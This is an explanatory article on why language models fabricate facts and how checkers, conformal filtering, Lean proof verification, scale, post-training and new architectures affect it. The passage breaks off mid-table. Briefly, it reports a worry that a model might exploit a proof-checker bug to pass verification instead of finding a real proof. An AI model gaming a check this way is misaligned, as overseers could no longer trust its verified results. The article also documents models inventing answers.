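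Suppose a draft states that Adam Kalai finished his dissertation in 2005 and was born on 3 July. The system would search, find that he finished it in 2001, and correct the year. If the system found no reliable page that gave his birthday, it would delete the date.

The method replaces a hard question, whether the model knows something, with an easier one, whether a passage supports a claim. Small programs can answer the easier question fairly well. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a program with 184 million parameters that checked claims against documents matched or outperformed much larger language models that gave confidence scores, and it used a small fraction of the computation.

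Such checkers are imperfect: they miss some false claims and delete some true ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and that the checker catches 80% of the false claims but also deletes 4% of the true ones. The share of false claims drops from 5% to about 1%, but the checker deletes almost as many true claims (38) as false ones (40).

Checking claims separately can also miss errors that aren't in any single claim. For example, every sentence in a summary of a drug trial may be accurate even though the summary leaves out the side effects. The checker may also accept a false claim because the search returns a page that supports it but was fabricated by another model.

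### Deleting claims until an error bound holds

Ordinary checking does not tell a user how likely the final answer is to be free of errors. Conformal factuality, a method from Mohri and Hashimoto's *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), lets that probability be set in advance. It deletes the most doubtful claims from an answer, and uses questions with checked answers to decide how many to delete.

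It begins by scoring each claim. The best of their scores comes from sampling five more answers to the same question and counting how many support the claim. An invented example shows how this might look for an answer about Kalai:

| Claim | Other answers that support it | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| He researches machine learning | 5 | Yes |
| He finished his dissertation in 2001 | 3 | Yes |
| He finished it at Harvard | 2 | No |
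| He was born on 3 July | 1 | No |

If the system keeps only claims with a score of at least 3, both errors disappear. The lowest safe cutoff for this answer is therefore 3. The full procedure is:

1. Collect answers to n questions, called the calibration set, and have people label every claim as right or wrong.
2. Find the lowest safe cutoff for each answer, above which no false claim remains.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate α, such as 20%.
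4. Sort the n cutoffs from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores below this cutoff, and have a model join the remaining claims into readable text.

The guarantee is

P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α

With 50 calibration answers and α at 20%, the system uses the 41st-lowest cutoff. The new answer also has a lowest safe cutoff, but it is unknown. If the new question is of the same kind as the other 50, the new answer's cutoff is equally likely to fall in any of 51 positions relative to theirs. The chance that it is at or below the one the system uses is therefore 41/51, or just over 80%.

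The guarantee would hold even with random scores, but the system would have to delete many more true claims. The guarantee also covers whole answers, which matters because a low error rate per claim can still leave an error in most long answers.

A stricter guarantee requires more labelled answers, because α cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1). A developer who wanted 99.9% of answers to be error-free would need at least 999 labelled answers.

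### How much of the answer survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tried the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three sets. For biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, but the method removed around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the method removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, the share rose by a similar amount, and the method removed about a tenth of the claims.

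The filtered answers were often still useful. In GPT-4's biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date of birth and supposed award nominations but left his work for *The Globe and Mail* and his teaching. It removed everything about Luis Guillermo Rivera, a Colombian high jumper, and the system recommended a search engine.

The guarantee holds only on average, over both questions and possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly divided their small sets in half, the share of correct answers varied between divisions with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. A company that calibrates once on a few dozen questions could therefore promise 80% correct answers and deliver 70%.

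The method's most serious limit is that it assumes future questions and answers resemble those in the calibration set. When Chen and colleagues calibrated it on claims from GPT-4 and applied it to answers from other models, the share of correct answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee, but the method then returned many more empty answers.

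Chen and colleagues point out that an empty answer counts as correct under the guarantee, so a system can meet a very strict target by saying almost nothing. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports the same trade-off when a question requires several searches. Conformal factuality can provide a statistical guarantee, but a developer should also publish how many answers are empty and how many true claims remain.

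### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics offers a much stronger check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking because it takes so many steps. In Lean, a programming language for this purpose, a proof is a piece of code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A model may still fabricate in its drafts, but the kernel rejects any proof that relies on an invented theorem or a step that does not follow.

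On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read with care. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct after four checks:

- **The statement is right.** Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
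- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it without errors. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists 175,187 modules, and reports that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. One of them needed only 28 minutes for the whole proof.

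The communities used several checkers because a kernel can have bugs. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that discoveries of these bugs spiked in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so unless someone asked it to. Breitner therefore wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

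OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke the argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on that manuscript. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. A sign error is a reasoning mistake rather than a fabrication, but Lean would reject a proof containing either.

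### What the proof checker leaves unchecked

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the accompanying prose. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the false version as a statement, though no one could prove it.

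The opposite mistake, wording a statement so that it is too easy to prove, is more dangerous. If a theorem accidentally assumes that a number is both greater than 3 and less than 2, it is true whatever its conclusion, since no such number exists. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader could take the theorem for an important result.

A paper's code can also contain a valid proof of less than the paper claims. Xena found that in about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw both the paper and its code could easily assume it did, just as a reader may assume that a real citation supports the sentence before it.

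A person who understands both the formal statement and the prose still has to compare them. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already had the statement. It is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom announced it had proved in Lean. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the key definitions.

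### Why most facts have no such checker

Checking Adam Kalai's birthday requires a record, because nobody can derive the date from axioms. The checker has to find the record, decide whether it concerns the right person and trust whoever wrote it. Ordinary language also makes checking difficult. Two competent lawyers may disagree about whether a court "rejected" an argument or merely did not need to consider it, because that is a matter of interpretation.

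A program can check some parts of an ordinary answer. It can redo a sum, run code, confirm that a court case exists or search a document for an exact quotation. Each check takes little effort and almost completely stops one kind of fabrication. But even an exact quotation can mislead. Hirsch and colleagues found that between 4% and 6% of the excerpts that two systems had copied word for word from web pages lacked needed context.

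### Whether a system with tools counts

A sceptic could say that a model which needs a search engine and a checker still fabricates, and that the other software only hides its inventions. This is true of Lean, which does not make a model fabricate less in its drafts. The objection also matters in practice, because searches fail and companies leave out checks to save money.

Content supported by a retrieved page is not fabricated, because fabrication is content without support in what a model learned or was given. A model cannot have learned about events after its training ended, so if it were banned from using tools, it would always have to abstain on the day's news. Looking things up is not dishonest in people either, such as when a doctor checks a dose.

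Even with good tools, a model has to search when necessary, identify irrelevant results and act on warnings. GPT-5 nano failed to act on a warning about its dead links. A system should count as avoiding fabrication only if it abstains when its tools don't supply the answer. A tester can check this by asking the same questions with search working normally, with search returning nothing, and with search returning plausible pages about the wrong thing. A system that fabricates only when search returns nothing is still guessing from memory, and its developer should not advertise it as a model that does not make things up.

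## Whether more scale would solve it

A model that has already learned a fact doesn't need to make up an answer when a search returns nothing. Larger models learn more facts than smaller ones, so some people expect fabrication to disappear as developers add parameters, training data and computation. Others think no amount of scale will eliminate it.

### The arguments

The simplest argument for scale is that larger models learn more facts, which leaves fewer for them to make up. Larger models also tend to be better at judging their own answers. In experiments at Anthropic, Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether their own answers were true, a method called P(True), and it worked better with larger models.

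Models have gained other abilities abruptly. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI associates the start of its groundbreaking results in mathematics with a particular level of pretraining. If models came to recognise what they don't know just as abruptly, today's error rates would be a poor guide to the next generation's.

Steady improvement can look abrupt. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a ten-step task 11% of the time, but at 95% per step it completes 60% of such tasks. Similarly, if errors are independent, a factual answer containing 50 claims has an 8% chance of being error-free when 5% of claims are false, and a 95% chance when 0.1% are. Users might therefore see fabrication end suddenly. But the error rate per claim would have to fall fiftyfold, and this arithmetic is no reason to expect that it will.

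One argument against scale is that new rare facts keep appearing. Every day courts decide cases and companies release software, and most of the details appear in only a few documents or in none. People also tend to ask better models harder questions, so a model that knows more may still face many questions it can't answer.

The other main argument is that a model can answer more questions correctly without getting better at flagging the ones it can't answer. A model that gets 90% of answers right can still make up the other 10%, and users are less likely to check a model that is usually right.

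### How many facts fit in a model

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much a model can store. They trained small models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. When each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 100 repetitions, they stored about 1 bit.

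A full date of birth within the last century is one of about 36,500 possible days, so storing it takes about 15 bits (log₂ 36,500). Storing the dates of birth of all 8 billion people alive would take about 120 billion bits. That is a tenth of the 1.2 trillion bits that a model with 600 billion parameters, slightly smaller than DeepSeek-V3, could store at the higher density of 2 bits per parameter.

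A language model would need little extra capacity to recognise the people whose birthdays it has learned. In theory, about 7 extra bits per person would let a program recognise everyone on its list while mistaking only 1% of strangers for people on it. This estimate is optimistic because a real model must also store grammar, programming languages and everything else it knows. Still, lack of capacity is probably not the main reason large models fail to learn birthdays.

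The bigger obstacle is too little repetition. Most people's birthdays appear nowhere on the public web, let alone 1,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that when seven-eighths of the training data was junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored about a twentieth as much as they did without the junk. Labelling each text with the website it came from recovered much of the loss, which suggests that better-organised data can partly substitute for size.

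In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues found a similar dependence on repetition in real models. They counted how many pretraining documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Larger models did better, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on the rarest facts.

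Larger models need less repetition to remember a fact. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues showed in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) that larger models can recite more of their training text than smaller ones trained on the same data. A very large model might therefore remember many facts that it saw only once, and the singleton rate would then overstate how much it fabricates about those facts. Even so, it could not remember a fact that was missing from its training data, such as a birthday that nobody had published.

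### Size and hallucination in AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test with a penalty for wrong answers, measures knowledge by accuracy and guessing by the hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not get right). Jackson and colleagues compared both with parameter count for models whose developers publish their size. Accuracy clearly rose with size, but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

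The Qwen3.5 family shows how accuracy grows. These are the results that Jackson and colleagues had published by March 2026, with reasoning switched on:

| Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 billion | 12.8% |
| 9 billion | 14.7% |
| 27 billion | 21.0% |
| 122 billion | 24.7% |
| 397 billion | 31.4% |

Accuracy rises by about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. If that continued, a Qwen model would need to be about two million times larger than the largest one here to reach 90% accuracy.

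Models can also gain knowledge without getting larger. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had answered 65% of the same questions correctly. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes, but at Qwen's rate of improvement, Fable 5 would need thousands of times more parameters than the largest Qwen3.5 model to reach that score. Better data and training almost certainly explain much of its lead.

Reasoning also helps a model recall what it has stored. Turning it on raised the largest Qwen3.5 model's accuracy from 24% to 31% without changing its parameters. Another model in the family has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. It scored 20.5%, nearly as high as the 27-billion-parameter model, which suggests that factual knowledge depends more on how many parameters a model has than on how much computation it does per token.

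### A year of results

The first table covers version 1 of the test. The last column converts the hallucination rate into wrong answers among all the questions.

| Model, version 1 | Results from | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 56% | 88% | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55% | 50% | 22 |
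| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 65% | 64% | 22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63% | 51% | 19 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 50% | 15% | 8 |

Between the two Gemini 3 models, Google cut the hallucination rate by 38 points while accuracy barely changed. The improvement therefore came from declining many questions that the older model, Gemini 3 Pro, would have answered wrongly, not from greater knowledge. GPT-5.5 then set a record for accuracy, but its hallucination rate was almost as high as Gemini 3 Pro's.

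Very small models can have the lowest hallucination rates. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed MiniCPM5-1B, with about a billion parameters, at 1%. Other models of about that size know very little. Llama 3.2 1B got 7% of the questions right and Gemma 3 1B got 4%. A tiny model with a low hallucination rate has learned to decline almost every question, which takes very little scale but isn't very useful.

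The second table covers version 1.1, which has different questions. The accuracy for Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from its net score and hallucination rate.

| Model, version 1.1 | Results from | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 48% | 4% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October 2026 | 58% | 11% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 65% | 50% | 17 |
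| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 79% | 57% | 12 |

Gemini 4 Argon's results show why rates from the two versions should not be compared. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives a rate of 15% on version 1. A month later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 4% for the same model on version 1.1, while GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed, from 51% to 50%. This may be because version 1 contained more faulty questions, which distort a cautious model's rate much more than that of a model that often guesses.

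Google's next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, knew more than Argon but guessed more. Its guessing rate also depends on the reasoning setting. It was 11% at high effort in October, but by December Artificial Analysis listed it at 4% at medium effort. If the model did not change in between, more reasoning made it more likely to answer questions it got wrong.

### What size and post-training each contribute

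The results are easier to interpret with a formula for the error rate:

error rate = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

Scale mainly raises accuracy, and post-training can greatly lower the hallucination rate. Either change reduces the error rate. At a 50% hallucination rate, raising accuracy from 40% to 80% cuts the error rate from 30% to 10%. At 55% accuracy, lowering the hallucination rate from 88% to 4% cuts the error rate from about 40% to about 2%.

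Scale alone is an inefficient way to reach a very low error rate. A model with a hallucination rate of 50% would have to answer 99.8% of all questions correctly to get its error rate down to 0.1%. A model that knew only half the answers could reach the same error rate by reducing its hallucination rate to 0.2%. It would abstain on nearly half the questions, so more knowledge would still make it more useful.

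The effects of size and post-training cannot be fully separated. Post-training can improve recall, and a larger model may have a better internal signal of uncertainty for post-training to use. Companies also rarely disclose what they changed between two models. But the evidence suggests that post-training is the main influence on whether a model guesses. Gemini's rate fell while its accuracy stayed constant, some of the most knowledgeable models have high rates, and some tiny models have low ones. The training experiments with Llama 3.1 8B also fit this explanation, since a different reward removed most of the wrong answers without changing the model's size.

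### When newer models invented more

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, show that post-training can also make fabrication worse. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports the company's tests of them on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The last column of the table adds the models' accuracy on version 1 of AA-Omniscience, from Jackson and colleagues.

| Model | PersonQA accuracy | PersonQA hallucination rate | AA-Omniscience accuracy |
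|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 25% |

On PersonQA, the newer o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 but had twice its hallucination rate. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it gets more right and more wrong. If accuracy and hallucination rate are both shares of all questions, o1 abstained on about 37% of them and o3 on only 8%. OpenAI pointed to o4-mini's smaller size as a reason for its results, since smaller models have less world knowledge. It said more research was needed to understand the findings.

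A lack of scale does not explain o3's results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that after pretraining, o3 predicted text about as well as the older GPT-4o. Yet o3 scored 149 on a general measure of capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. This training made o3 much better at solving problems but evidently did not teach it to decline questions about people.

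The reversal did not last long in ordinary use. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that with web browsing, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were false, compared with 12.7% of o3's. The share of answers with a major error fell from 22% to 4.8%. Without search, GPT-5 still had a hallucination rate of 81% on AA-Omniscience that November. ChatGPT's users were getting fewer errors, but that did not mean the model had become good at admitting ignorance.

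### Falling pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives figures for how well the company's base models predict text and proposes this as a shared measure of progress. The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, the quantity that pretraining minimises. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) defines it as the average, over tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

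A lower loss means better prediction. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news, and the model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics had about 0.76. The typical probability given to the right token (the geometric mean) therefore rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. OpenAI expects further new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If a threshold exists, OpenAI's models are now approaching it faster, but nobody knows where it would be. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that "not one soul upon the Earth"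 had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

As its loss falls, a model may need fewer repetitions to remember a rare fact, and it may get better at working out facts that are partly predictable, such as a person's nationality. Scale can't help with a birthday that appears nowhere in the training data and can't be worked out from anything else. The best possible prediction gives each of 365 dates the same probability, so the loss on that date is ln 365, or about 5.9, however large the model is.

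Average loss is also a poor measure of whether a model has learned rare facts. Suppose a text contains one unknown birthday for every 10,000 tokens, and each date is a single token. A model that learned all those birthdays perfectly would lower its average loss by only 5.9/10,000, or about 0.0006. The drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 is about 250 times as large, and could have happened without the model learning any birthdays. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own computer code, where birthdays hardly matter.

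The loss also doesn't show whether a model abstains. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage at which Anthropic teaches its models honesty, among other things. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they were released almost three years apart. During that time, OpenAI released o3, which made things up more than its predecessor, and gpt-5-thinking, which made things up much less than o3 when it could search. Fabrication therefore changed a lot with little change in loss.

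The more recent figures are harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra came out after the loss had begun to fall quickly, and its hallucination rate on version 1 was 51%, compared with 86% for GPT-5.5. Better pretraining may have contributed, but OpenAI probably also changed the post-training. A useful experiment would be to give two base models with different losses the same post-training and compare their error rates at the same coverage.

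### The record of predictions

None of the best-known predictions about hallucination came with a test, so deciding whether they came true takes some judgement. In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, wrote on Twitter that "LLM hallucinations will be largely eliminated by 2025".

Suleyman's prediction that hallucinations would be largely eliminated was wrong, even if the deadline is taken to be the end of 2025. In November 2025, the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience gave wrong answers to 39 of every 100 questions. Suleyman's best defence would be that those questions are deliberately hard. On prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, and with web search, only 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were false. But 5.8% of its answers had a major error, which is too many to say that hallucinations were largely eliminated.

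Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was more careful. In June 2023, he told an audience in India that "we will get the hallucination problem to a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years". That prediction has held up fairly well for products with search, although o3, released just before the two years were up, hallucinated more than its predecessor. He was wrong to add that by then "we won't still talk about these". OpenAI researchers were still working on the problem in September 2025, when they published *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

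The sceptics' record is better on fabrication than on language models in general. In *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4* (December 2022), published before the model's release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted that "fluent hallucinations will still be common, and easily induced". He was right about GPT-4, and the description fitted leading models for years afterwards. This was a safer prediction than Suleyman's, because it required only that a known problem persist for one more generation. Marcus's earlier essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) has held up much worse, given what language models have since done in mathematics.

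Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the strongest claim. On a slide for a March 2023 talk, he wrote that models which generate text one token at a time "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc.", because small errors multiply as an answer gets longer. He set no deadline, so the passage of time alone cannot refute the claim. No model has met the standard if "factual" means never wrong. But if it means rarely wrong on the questions a model attempts, Gemini 4 Argon's results are strong evidence against him, because it attempted about half of a very hard set of questions and got only about 4% of those answers wrong.

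## Whether a different kind of model would solve it

LeCun's claim that language models cannot be made factual rests on a short calculation. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct answers, and no later token can bring it back. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 5,000-token answer has less than a 1% chance. In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepted that training can lower this rate but wrote that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He proposes a model that is just as fluent but does not generate text one token after another.

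LeCun stated his main assumption on his slide, which included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

### Whether errors compound

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same for every token, errors are independent, and errors are permanent.

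The first is clearly false. In "Kalai finished his dissertation in 2001", the year is much more likely to be wrong than the word "his". *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses one error rate for "key" tokens and a much lower one for the rest. It cites research that puts 5% to 10% of tokens in the key group, but that research mostly measured how much a token depends on distant text, not whether it states a fact.

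Concentrating the risk of error in a few key tokens helps less than it seems to. If 1,000-token answers contain one error on average, about 37% of them will have no errors, whether the risk is spread over all 1,000 tokens or concentrated in 90 of them. The odds improve only if longer answers have proportionally fewer key tokens, as Arbuzov and colleagues suggest. That is plausible for an essay that develops one idea, but a longer biography needs more names and dates.

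In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether one error leads to more. They had GPT-4o write biographies and checked each claim. An error made the next claim only slightly more likely to be wrong and had no measurable effect on later ones. They also planted errors in the opening sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and let the model continue. The model got 91.2% of later claims right with the planted errors and 90.8% without them.

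Longer biographies were still less accurate. The share of correct claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model was running out of facts it had learned well. Its claims were two to three percentage points more accurate when it wrote 200 words on each of two parts of a person's life than when it wrote 400 words on one part.

These results are evidence against drift, but a text with more claims still has more chances to contain an error. The biographies had about 60 claims after the first sentence. If 91% of claims are right and errors are independent, fewer than 1% of such biographies will contain no errors. The real share of error-free biographies is probably higher, because errors cluster.

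In some tasks, early errors do lead to later ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. When they filled the earlier conversation with wrong totals, the models made more mistakes on later steps. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

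The weakest assumption is that errors are permanent. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) restates the worry that a model cannot roll back an early error. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that generating text token by token lowers reliability. The version titled *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes that later tokens never undo an error. A model cannot delete a token, but it can write that the last step was wrong and try again. If it does this in its reasoning, the user sees only the corrected answer.

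Miranda suggests a formula that allows recovery. Suppose an answer goes wrong with probability e at each token, and an answer that has gone wrong recovers with probability r. In a long text, the share of the time that it is on track approaches

r / (r + e)

If e is 0.1% and r is 1%, this is 91%, however long the text is. Miranda proposes testing which formula fits real systems better but gives no results.

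The Riemann hypothesis proof is strong evidence that a checker can let a model that makes mistakes produce a long, correct proof. Without any way to correct mistakes, a model would need an error rate below one in 24 million lines to have an even chance of writing 17 million correct lines. With Lean, it can discard a step that fails and try another.

The compounding argument also does not explain fabrication in short answers. At an error rate of 0.1% per token, a five-token birthday should be right 99.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 got Kalai's birthday wrong in all three attempts because it had not learned the date, and generating the tokens in a different order would not have fixed that.

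### What the proofs say about new designs

The proofs about rare facts apply to more than today's language models. Das and Srivastava treat a model as any procedure that takes a collection of text and returns a probability for every possible statement. They leave out the architecture and training method so that their results could also cover designs nobody has invented yet.

The bounds therefore apply to a model that writes whole passages at once. They also apply to a model with a database built from its training text, because a fact missing from the text is also missing from the database. Existing models can also use the ways around the bounds, such as abstaining or looking facts up.

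### Fact stores built in during pretraining

An ordinary model with search has already memorised many facts, which it may use instead of what it finds. A limited memory language model learns during pretraining to look facts up instead of memorising them. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, introduced the method. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, developed a more flexible version, which works as follows:

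1. Small annotation programs mark the facts in the training text, such as names and dates.
2. The model trains on the text but gets no reward for predicting the marked words. It learns instead to produce a special marker just before a fact.
3. Software puts the marked facts in a store, indexed by the model's activations at each marker.
4. When the model produces a marker while answering, the software finds the closest match in the store and copies it into the text.

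The table compares models with 360 million parameters trained on the same text. PopQA questions are about relatively obscure subjects, and FActScore is the share of claims in biographies that are supported. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | SimpleQA Verified | PopQA | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1.3 | 18.9 | 11.9 |
| Ordinary model with retrieved passages | 15.3 | 33.9 | not given |
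| Model with a fact store | 21.7 | 50.6 | 33.3 |
| The same model with lookups disabled | 0.5 | 17.3 | 16.2 |

This is a large improvement for such a small model, and the model did about as well as the ordinary one on general language tasks. Feldman and colleagues point out that its SimpleQA Verified score is higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but that comparison is generous to the small model because the test is meant to be closed-book. The retrieval system they compared it with was simple, yet it still did better than the fact store on general trivia, 42.5 to 36.9.

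Two-thirds of the claims in the model's biographies still had no support. Feldman and colleagues examined 45 of its wrong answers on PopQA. In 32, the model looked up the right kind of fact but retrieved the wrong entry. In 12, it never made the right lookup, and in only one did it retrieve the right fact and fail to use it. When asked who wrote *Rage*, a title shared by at least five books, the model answered Bob Woodward, but the answer key had Jonathan Kellerman. When asked who directed the film *The Photo*, it retrieved the name of a cinematographer.

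The method therefore removes much of the need to memorise facts, but the model can now go wrong by retrieving the wrong entry. Such an error can be harder to spot than an ordinary guess, because the answer comes from a real entry about something else. A developer can, however, trace the error to that entry.

### Symbolic knowledge and rules

Gary Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic systems, which store knowledge as explicit statements and apply rules to them. The best argument for this is that a database either contains a fact or does not, and that rules can catch contradictions, such as a degree awarded before the student was born. The combination can work well when the rules are complete, as they are in the proof checker Lean.

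*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) tested the database half of this idea. It connected existing Qwen3 models to YAGO, a database of about 109 million facts, each stored as a subject, relation and object, such as "Paris, population, 2,047,602". The models were fine-tuned to pause before stating a fact and request it from the database. Each relation has its own token, so a model cannot request a relation that does not exist.

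The database raised the smallest model's accuracy on obscure PopQA questions from 16% to 79%. That model has 0.6 billion parameters; the model with 8 billion parameters got 27% without the database. The test was easier than real use because Crespin and colleagues had replaced ambiguous names with exact Wikipedia titles. On biographies, the database raised the smallest model's FActScore from 23% to 53%, so nearly half its claims still lacked support.

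They also tested whether the models would follow the database when it contradicted what they had learned in training. They swapped facts between entries so that, for example, Paris might get London's population. A 4-billion-parameter model trained to use the database gave the altered answer 96% of the time. An ordinary model with the same facts in its prompt did so 87% of the time, and only 78% of the time for the most popular subjects, which it had presumably learned best.

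The design is weakest when the database has no answer. The software then sends the model a failure signal, which gives it the information it needs to abstain. But Crespin and colleagues deliberately trained the model to continue from memory in these cases, by returning the signal for 10% of the lookups in training. With an empty database, the smallest model's PopQA accuracy was 18%, barely above where it started. Training the model to say "I don't know" after a failed lookup would be a simple change and could prevent many of these fabrications.

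KARLA has no rules for drawing conclusions, and its developers leave questions that require several lookups to future work, so it only partly tests Marcus's proposal. Outside mathematics and programming, the harder task is writing rules that cover ordinary claims.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion language model starts with a passage of blanks and fills them in over many rounds, usually beginning with the words to which it assigns the highest probability. It can use the words on both sides of a blank. In principle, it could also change an early word that no longer fits, which would answer LeCun's objection directly.

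*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared two diffusion models with ordinary models of similar size on three tasks from HalluLens. One of the diffusion models, Dream, started from the parameters of Qwen2.5, the ordinary model it was compared with, so the two had learned much the same facts.

| Result | Llama 3 8B | LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5 7B | Dream 7B (diffusion) |
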